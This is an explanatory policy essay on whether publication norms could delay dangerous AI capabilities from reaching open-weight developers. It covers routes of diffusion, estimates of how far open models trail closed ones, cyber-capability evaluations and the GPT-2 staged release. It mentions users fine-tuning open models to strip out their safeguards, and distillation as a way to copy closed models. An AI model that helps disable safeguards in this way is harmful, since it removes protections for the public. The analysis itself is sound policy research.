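# How publication norms could delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to open-weight developers

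## What a lab can withhold, and how capabilities reach open-weight developers

Publication norms in artificial intelligence are shared expectations among labs, authors and journals about what to disclose about a new capability, when, and to whom. They matter most for dangerous capabilities, meaning model abilities that could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm, chiefly through cyber attacks or biology. The lab that first builds a model with such capabilities can run it on its own servers, refuse harmful requests and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Those controls protect the public only until another developer builds a similarly capable model and lets anyone download it. Publication norms are one proposed way to delay that release.

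An open-weight model is one that anyone can download. Its weights are the numerical parameters, set in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all. Open-weight models are often loosely called "open-source", though many developers release the weights but not the training data. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names as open-weight developers the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, along with OpenAI, which is better known for closed models but released gpt-oss-120b for download in August 2025. In late 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment written for governments.

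A company that finds people misusing its closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model, but a developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded over three million times a month, and that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models (trained them further on a small set of examples) specifically to disable safeguards. The hardware and expertise needed to run the largest models still limit who can misuse them, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes the misuse risk from those models mainly to well-resourced actors.

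The first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level therefore matters more than later ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a test of "marginal risk", meaning how much a release adds to the danger from models and other technologies already available. By that test a late release may add little, though the report warns that small additions can accumulate.

### What a lab can keep back

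A lab can decide separately whether to release each part of its work. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, lists the parts as research insights, data, the model, code, and an interface that lets outsiders use the model. Each part a lab releases saves developers who build on its work a different expense.

A developer who can download a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of building the model. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study of how rivals caught up with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on computing to build an equivalent, including failed attempts. Running BLOOM, a downloadable model of the same class, for 24 hours cost about $240.

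Published training code saves other developers engineering work, though how much depends on the code. The Partnership on AI points out that code for training on a single graphics processor is far less open to misuse than code that scales to hundreds of them. Published data saves developers the work of collecting and cleaning it. For GPT-3, this was a small expense. Rethink Priorities estimates that the raw training text cost roughly $660,000, and that the total computing cost was about 31 times that. Data that few others could gather, such as unpublished laboratory results, might be harder to replace.

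A technical paper usually describes the method, including the model's architecture, the training procedure, and the settings that worked. Other developers can then skip the experiments needed to find them. Rethink Priorities concluded that the need for algorithmic insights did not slow the developers who followed GPT-3 much, because most of those insights were public. The scarce inputs were computing power and skilled engineers. This finding tells us little about what secrecy would have achieved, because OpenAI had not tried it.

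Model outputs are the answers that a closed model gives its users. A follower can use them to measure how good the model is and, more usefully, to train its own model. A lab can limit how many requests each customer makes, but it cannot withhold the answers it sells.

The last item is the bare news that a capability exists. Other developers learn from it that a costly project is likely to work, although they get no instructions. Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up its rivals. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, but they seem to have lacked the conviction that scaling up language models would be worthwhile. The ranking is one analyst's judgement from nine case studies, but it suggests that even the least revealing disclosure can matter a great deal. News of a capability is also the hardest item to withhold,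 because a lab that wants defenders to prepare has to tell them what is coming.

### The routes of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of models, methods, data or know-how from one developer to others. It happens in several ways.

- Open publication: a developer posts its own weights. BigScience, an international research collaboration, did this with BLOOM in 2022.
- Replication: a follower builds a model of equal ability from what it knows of the original. Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, 23 months after OpenAI published its paper.
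- Incremental research: a follower changes an existing method somewhat and gets a comparable or better model. DeepMind had Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, within seven months.
- Independent discovery: two developers arrive at the same idea separately. Rethink Priorities saw little of this in GPT-3's case, but estimated that without OpenAI's papers someone else would have got there, or found the scaling laws behind it, in about six months (90% confidence interval: one to 18).
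- Distillation: a follower trains its model on the outputs of another. It might, for instance, send a closed model 100,000 programming problems through the ordinary paid service, keep the worked answers and use them as training examples.
- Theft, leaks and staff moves: weights or know-how leave the lab without its consent. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request in 2023, and someone put the weights online a week later, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recount. Know-how can also leave quite lawfully: several of the people who built GPT-3 at OpenAI went on to found Anthropic.

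Withholding weights closes only the first of these routes. Keeping the method secret slows replication and incremental research, and limiting access to the model slows distillation. Publication rules do little to prevent theft, which is a security problem, or to prevent a rival from independently having the same idea.

A norm therefore delays diffusion only if it slows the fastest route to downloadable weights. Suppose, for illustration, that an open-weight developer could match a new model in eight months by distillation, in 12 by replication from a published paper, and in 15 by independent discovery. If the lab withholds the paper and replication now takes 18 months, the wait is still eight months because distillation is unaffected. If the lab instead publishes the paper and blocks distillation, the wait rises to 12 months. Doing both raises it to 15 months, the time independent discovery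 takes, and withholding more would not extend it further.

In practice, these routes overlap. Rethink Priorities describes a "diffusion cascade", in which public datasets, smaller models, software tools and details of method each make the next model easier to build, so a developer trying to catch up usually uses several routes at once. Someone must also be willing to release the resulting model. DeepMind quickly matched GPT-3 with Gopher but did not release the weights, so its success did not give anyone else a model to download.

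The arithmetic also explains why the proposals focus on norms, which bind many developers, and seldom on one lab's restraint. If a second lab publishes the method that the first withheld, open-weight developers can still get it. The Partnership on AI lists other ways that uncoordinated caution can fail. In one, a competitor uses the first lab's delay to launch a similar system before anyone has worked out protections. In another, a lab misjudges which parts of its work are safe to publish, and a student reconstructs the rest.

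### Staged release, restricted release and non-publication

In a staged release, the developer publishes in steps and watches for harm between them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing smaller versions first. The developer eventually releases everything unless it sees a reason to stop.

A restricted release gives the model only to selected users, such as companies that defend critical software, and can last indefinitely. If those users receive the weights, one careless or disloyal recipient can undo the restriction by leaking them, as happened with Llama. If they instead access the model through the developer's servers, the developer keeps the weights, and only the selected users can distill the model.

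Non-publication means the lab tells outsiders nothing useful about how it built the model and gives them no access to it. This closes more routes to open-weight developers than the other two options, but it has the greatest drawbacks, because independent researchers cannot check the lab's claims or build protections against the model. The lab's own scientists also lose credit for their discovery. The Partnership on AI suggests addressing this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code they can later use to prove the text existed on a given date.

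Any of these arrangements needs a rule for when it ends. A lab can set in advance a date to release the work or to reconsider releasing it. It can also wait for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. This last trigger makes sense because the fastest route determines when a capability reaches open-weight developers, so withholding the work adds little delay once a rival is about to publish.

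### An early attempt to write the rules

In May 2021 the Partnership on AI tried to turn such ideas into general practice with its paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. The paper came out of two years of meetings with researchers and companies, and made six recommendations, two for each of three groups.

Individual researchers should say more in their papers about what the work contributes, why they did it, its possible consequences, and how much computing power it took. They should also make discussion of consequences an ordinary part of research. Research leaders should review possible harms early, while a project can still change course, and commend staff who point harms out. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences of their work. They should also set up a separate panel, drawn from several disciplines, to review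 papers that pose significant risk. The panel could redact passages, ask for a staged release, or limit the code to vetted people.

Only the sixth recommendation is about withholding anything. The other five are meant to get researchers to think, and the request for computing figures adds a disclosure that shows others how much computing they would need to copy the work. The Partnership on AI wanted these figures partly so that people assessing threats could judge who had the resources to do so. The white paper relies on conferences and journals, though it concedes that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review. It largely leaves aside the release of commercial products, through which most people now encounter frontier models. The Partnership also could not point to any agreement in the field on which research counts as risky. It suggested looking at an advisory body like the US board that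 reviews dangerous biology, and noted that this board had once recommended redactions and then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript.

There is little evidence of what became of the recommendations. The Partnership on AI advertised for a research fellow to study the field's difficulties in adopting publication norms. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had required a statement of broader impact in 2020 and introduced a checklist for authors in 2021, so part of the programme was under way before the white paper appeared. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (2024) examined more than 2,000 works on language models from 2020 to 2024 and found that ethics disclaimers had become less common, although conference checklists did reduce some of the faults it looked for. Authors may have completed what conferences required and let the voluntary part lapse. But the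 decline in disclaimers does not show whether any lab held back a dangerous method. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, addressed its recommendations to the labs, which have more to withhold than conferences do.

### What the added time is for

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. In her view, developers can lengthen this period by delaying wide availability, and forecasters can lengthen it by giving clearer warning before the capability arrives.

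In cyber security, defenders can use the time to find and patch flaws, build the newest models into defensive software, and help the operators of power grids and hospitals change their practices. In biology, they can screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines and broad-spectrum drugs, stockpile protective equipment and watch for outbreaks. Bernardi and colleagues group such measures by whether they make a harmful use harder to attempt, stop the attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. Researchers can also work on safeguards that keep working after a model is downloaded, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described as still immature.

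These jobs take very different amounts of time. A software company may patch a known flaw within days, but replacing old control systems across an electricity grid or preparing a new vaccine for mass production can take years. Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short for the adaptation it is meant to allow.

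## How far open-weight models trail the leading labs

The first open-weight model to reach a given level of capability already arrives some time after the first closed model to do so, even without any agreement to withhold anything. A publication norm would have to lengthen this lag. Most estimates for 2026 put it between two and seven months, though an analysis of unpublished tests gives eight to ten. Much of the variation comes from how researchers calculate the lag and which tasks they use to test the models.

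### How researchers compute a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model and count the time between their release dates.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a table in May 2026 that shows how this works. The table gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). This example uses four of its rows.

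| Model | Release | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, closed) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, closed) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8 to 161.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, closed) | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 152.4 to 163.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

Kimi K2.6 scores higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag is measured from Gemini 3 Pro. That lag is 153 days, or about five months.

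A small error in a model's score can change that figure by months, because the best closed score rises in steps. If Kimi K2.6's true score were 150.0, its match would be GPT-5 and the lag would be more than eight months. If it were 155, the match would be Claude Opus 4.6 and the lag would be about two and a half months. Both values are well inside Kimi K2.6's interval. The scores also shift between editions of the index. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, was 15 points below GPT-5 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and nine points below it in the May 2026 table.

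Epoch AI's own estimate averages over many days instead of relying on one pair of models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It randomly resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated every model's score each time, and counted the open model as having plausibly caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright.

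Those two extra months come entirely from how strictly Epoch judges whether the open model has caught up. Someone planning for a dangerous capability has reason to prefer the shorter figure, because the open model may already be good enough by then.

Counting every day also gives a longer lag than counting only release days, because the lag grows each day until a better open model comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest example. When Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

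Another method measures the time between when a closed model first passes a threshold, such as 40% on a benchmark, and when an open-weight model first does. This comes closest to the definition of lag, but it requires results for all the important models on the same benchmark. It also leaves out thresholds that only closed models have passed.

All three methods measure the age of the closed models that open developers have already matched. A publication norm would instead affect how long open developers take to match today's best closed model, and nobody can observe that until they match it.

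### Estimates of the general lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the average lag since January 2023 was three months, or about seven ECI points. Its estimate for early 2026 is four months, or eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to 11 points. Eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because it is small and the second estimate covers only five months.

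Raschka used a different measure, the Progress Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and assessed each major open-weight model on the day its weights came out. Most were two to six months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind at its release, so the leading Chinese model was about three months ahead of it. These figures show no steady trend and depend heavily on which company has just released a model.

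The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimated the lag at about six months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates a model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released for download on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

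To combine its tests, CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each AI model has an ability, θ, and each test question has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model answers correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly, and its chance rises as θ exceeds δ. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties together, from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The method accounts for the difficulty of each test, so taking easier tests does not raise a model's estimated ability. It still assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is a poor fit for a model that is strong in mathematics but weak in long software projects.

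Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation. Both causes are plausible, but the nine-month figure is a projection. The article also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, however, Raschka found the Kimi model only three months behind. A difference in points does not translate directly into time, because the leading labs may have gained most of those points very recently.

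### Estimates for cyber attack

General scores are a poor guide to any one dangerous capability. For cyber attack, several groups have measured the lag directly.

The most detailed study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. It compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on two kinds of test.

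The first was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen tasks suited a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write).

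The second was a simulated break-in called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

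CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on two sets of cyber tasks that CAISI chose. In one, ExploitBench, the model gets a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and must build the most powerful attack it can. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the security firm Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and ten professional experts to measure how long a task, in human working time, each AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test the building of attacks, into a cyber version of its index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied that index in October 2026 to GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor.

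| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated break-in | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated break-in | DeepSeek V4-Pro | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 7 months or more |
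| CAISI, cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 291 tasks | open models in general | closed models in general | 5.7 months |
| Barry, Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and CAISI used different tasks and both matched GLM-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, which gives more confidence in the comparison. A four-month lag can still leave a large difference in ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both already on sale, earned 38% and 41%.

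Lyptus estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by 5.7 months. By its figures, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models would therefore be able to handle tasks roughly half as long.

In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months. Its 2026 estimate of four to seven months is clearly shorter, but AISI warns against assuming that the lag will keep shrinking. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026. That month, two other closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Open developers may take longer to match those two, though *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, argues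 that GLM-5.3 already has similar strengths. Barry's longer estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from a different set of tests, so it does not show that the lag grew again between July and October.

Biology lacks comparable measurements. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them than the American models CAISI tested. But CAISI recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, without checking whether the answers were right. AISI says its cyber results do not support any conclusion about other fields.

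### Why the estimates disagree

The largest known source of disagreement between estimates of the lag is whether developers can see the test. One analysis applied the threshold method to nine public and eight private benchmarks and found about 110 cases in which an open-weight model passed a score that a closed model had passed earlier. In 2026 the lag was roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. If the private benchmarks are more accurate, the public ones understate the lag by almost half.

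Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, or leave the benchmark's questions in the training data, on purpose or through carelessness. Distillation may also improve a model's performance more on familiar kinds of question than on other tasks. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers optimise harder for public benchmarks than closed labs do, and lists this as one reason its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low.

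How far GLM-5.2 appears to trail the leading models depends on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software faults to repair, it scored 75%, against 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 42% against 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench partly because rewriting a whole program takes more sustained work than repairing a fault.

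An older comparison found an even wider gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* is a 2025 analysis of results from WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. It found that Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. Raschka's index put the same Llama model 71 days behind a closed model that was later and better than GPT-4. The WeirdML analysis also found that 11 months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched its advance on these tasks. Open-weight models have improved greatly since, but the case shows that a follower can match a breakthrough on popular tests and still fall well short of it on unfamiliar problems.

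Private benchmarks also have faults. Some are only partly private. OpenAI, for example, had access to problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which could have raised its scores and made the lag look longer than it was. Testers also run closed models more often than open ones, so a closed model has more chances to pass a threshold by luck. The estimate of eight to ten months is therefore more useful as evidence that public tests overstate open models' abilities than as a precise measure of the lag.

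Old benchmarks also stop distinguishing good models from better ones. On a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, CAISI recorded 98% for GLM-5.2, 96% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 99% for GPT-5.5, differences too small to rank them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that comparing models from several years on one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Newer benchmarks can still tell the models apart, but part of any change in the measured lag may then come from the switch in benchmarks.

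The lag also depends on task length. In the AISI study, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and nearly seven on the simulated break-in. Small weaknesses add up over a long sequence. For example, a model that completes each step with 98% reliability would finish 32 steps in a row about half the time, while one with 95% reliability would do so about one time in five. AISI gives its simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. This distinction matters to defenders because a human attacker could supply the plan and use the model for the individual steps. In that case, the shorter lag on narrow tasks may be the better warning.

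A third group of problems makes open models look weaker than they are. Tests can miss some of a model's ability without enough elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out its full ability. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, even though the prompt only tells the model how to format its answer.

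The amount of computing testers allow can matter far more. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take humans 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when limited to ten million. At the rate of progress the study found, that gain equals about ten months of improvement. If testers gave closed models even slightly more generous conditions than open ones, the difference could account for much of a five-month lag.

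Poor hosting can also exaggerate the measured gap, because it lowers only the open-weight models' scores. Researchers who want to keep a private test secret often avoid sending its questions to a Chinese developer's own service, and instead pay another company to run the downloaded model. That company may run it with a subtle fault or in a compressed form that lowers its scores. Few comparisons are as careful as CAISI's, which ran GLM-5.2 on servers CAISI rented itself and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

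These errors push in opposite directions, but taking the middle of all the estimates would not reliably cancel them. For cyber attack, the best supported estimate of the lag is four to seven months, because two governments tested the models themselves. The lag is probably longer on new kinds of task and on long projects that a model must carry out alone. Even Epoch AI's own estimates cover different kinds of task. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

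### The months before release

Every estimate so far measures the lag from the day a developer releases or announces a closed model. The lab has the model before then and can use it, test it and learn from it, while outsiders may not know what it can do.

OpenAI's o3 gives a rough idea of the size of the omission. Epoch AI's May 2026 table lists its publication date as 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model and some of its results, and its release date as 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores just above o3 on the ECI. It came out a little over nine months after o3's release and 13 months after the announcement, so counting from the announcement adds nearly four months to the lag. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed o3 between the two dates, and it also uses the strict rule that the open model must score higher.

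Epoch AI's calculation leaves out some models because it can score only those with enough public benchmark results, and the leading labs sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Raschka says his own figures have the same limitation, since labs may have reached the scores earlier with private models.

This omission matters a great deal for judging publication norms. Suppose a lab finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March, and an open-weight equivalent appears on 1 September. The measured lag is six months, although eight have passed since the lab first had the capability. Now suppose a norm leads the lab to hold its release until 1 June. Two outcomes are possible:

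- Open developers were working from their own ideas and still finish on 1 September. The measured lag falls to three months, though nobody obtained the open model any sooner.
- Open developers needed to distil the released model, and now finish on 1 December. The measured lag is still six months, though the norm delayed the open model by three.

The measured lag does not rise in either case, even though the norm worked in the second. A shorter or stable lag therefore does not prove that restraint has failed. To judge a norm, researchers would need to know when the lab first had the capability and estimate when the open model would have appeared without the norm. Labs seldom publish the first date, and researchers can only guess the second.

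The extra months inside a lab add to Toner's adaptation buffer only if defenders know what capabilities to expect. If the lab says nothing from January to June, defenders gain nothing from those five months unless the open model also arrives later. If it instead warns selected defenders in January, or lets them use the model under supervision, they can start work then, before the general release.

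### From the data centre to a home computer

The best open-weight models need expensive hardware, such as the data-centre chips on which CAISI ran GLM-5.2. There is therefore a second lag before a model that fits on an ordinary computer performs as well.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer gaming graphics card match the performance of the best AI models within a year. This estimate is older than most of those above, and the true lag may be longer if small models also do worse on unfamiliar tests. Combined with the general open-weight lag of about four months, it suggests that for up to eight months after open-weight models gain a capability, only people who can pay for larger machines can run a model that has it.

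That is a modest barrier, because people can rent the machines. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one full run of its simulated break-in costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But an attacker who rents leaves payment records and depends on a company that might notice the abuse and close the account. No such company is involved once an equally capable model can run on a home computer.

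## GPT-2 and GPT-3: weights withheld, methods published

OpenAI handled GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 in much the same way, publishing a paper on how each language model worked but withholding the full model's weights. Two master's students at Brown University trained their own copy of GPT-2 and posted its weights within the year. Nobody offered outsiders the weights of a GPT-3 equivalent for almost two years. The comparison is still useful, even though both models are now far behind the state of the art, because the biggest difference between the cases was the cost of making a copy.

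### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent English, though not reliably. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half its samples were reasonable. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water.

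OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses the company could foresee: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full GPT-2 model, the training code and the training data. It published a technical paper, the code for generating text and the weights of a much smaller version.

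The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and release it themselves, but hoped that fewer organisations would be able to do so at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

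In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach staged release and published the next size up. Two more steps followed.

| Date (2019) | Largest version available | Also released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release, model agreement for sharing with partners |
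| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) gives the date of the last step. OpenAI first listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected these counts, so both sets of figures appear in sources from the time.

Research groups at four institutions had access to the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public did: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI either gave them the model under a non-commercial contract or let them query it through a secure interface.

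The likelihood that others would copy GPT-2 influenced OpenAI's release timetable. When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, it said that many groups could already train something similar. The release therefore added little to what a determined group could already build.

### The copies

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 by June 2019, four months after OpenAI announced the model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it. This excludes the largest expense, computing, because Google lent him its specialised AI chips for free through a research programme. The training run took about a week on a cluster that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. He had never before used those chips or worked with the transformer, the type of neural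 network behind GPT-2.

OpenAI's paper left gaps that Leahy had to fill by guesswork, including how quickly to adjust the model's parameters as training went on. He also had to collect his own training text. In *Addendum*, he admits that his copy was not identical to the original. He also admits that his evaluation was flawed, partly because he had let test material mix with the training data, so it is unclear how good the copy was.

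Leahy announced that he would release the full model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the staged release, reports that he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. But he had already posted his code, instructions for building the dataset, and a smaller version of his model that was still slightly larger than the best model OpenAI had released by then. Anyone with similar computing power could have repeated the work.

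The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did release their copy. They had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2*, their account of the work, puts the cost of the training run at about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google again supplied the computing. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and hardly changed its settings. They built their dataset by OpenAI's published method, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On most of the standard texts they tried, their model predicted words about as well as OpenAI's.

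The students said they released the weights because so many people could make a copy that withholding theirs would achieve little, and because large language models were the best tool available for detecting text from other language models. They released their copy between OpenAI's August release and its final one in November.

In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and Grover's developers had both held back their larger models. The start-up AI21 Labs had released only a version of its text generator that was the same size as the public GPT-2. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

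That is evidence that a norm can spread without enforcement, since OpenAI had no authority over any of these groups. It is also evidence that such a norm fails easily. OpenAI withheld its full model from the public for nearly nine months, but the Brown copy reduced the effective delay to between six and nine months. If Leahy had kept to his plan, the delay would have been four and a half months.

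### What OpenAI found out about misuse

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three tiers: people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups, such as government-sponsored ones. They then monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

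This method could reveal little about the most capable groups, which do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Meanwhile, the research partners tested what the model could do. Cornell researchers had readers rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury centre showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

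OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone. If, for example, the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing and one article in 100 were machine-written, then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 correctly and 495 wrongly.

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This could mean that the staged release worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation looks more likely, because the Brown copy had already been public for part of that time and OpenAI reported no wave of abuse. The nine months produced a detector, a reusable contract for sharing models and some useful research, but no defence that worked well.

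### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics objected that OpenAI had generated publicity for a model that was not especially dangerous. In August 2019, MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned whether the attention was justified. OpenAI's own monitoring supports part of this complaint, because Solaiman and colleagues attributed early forum discussion of misuse to media coverage of the announcement.

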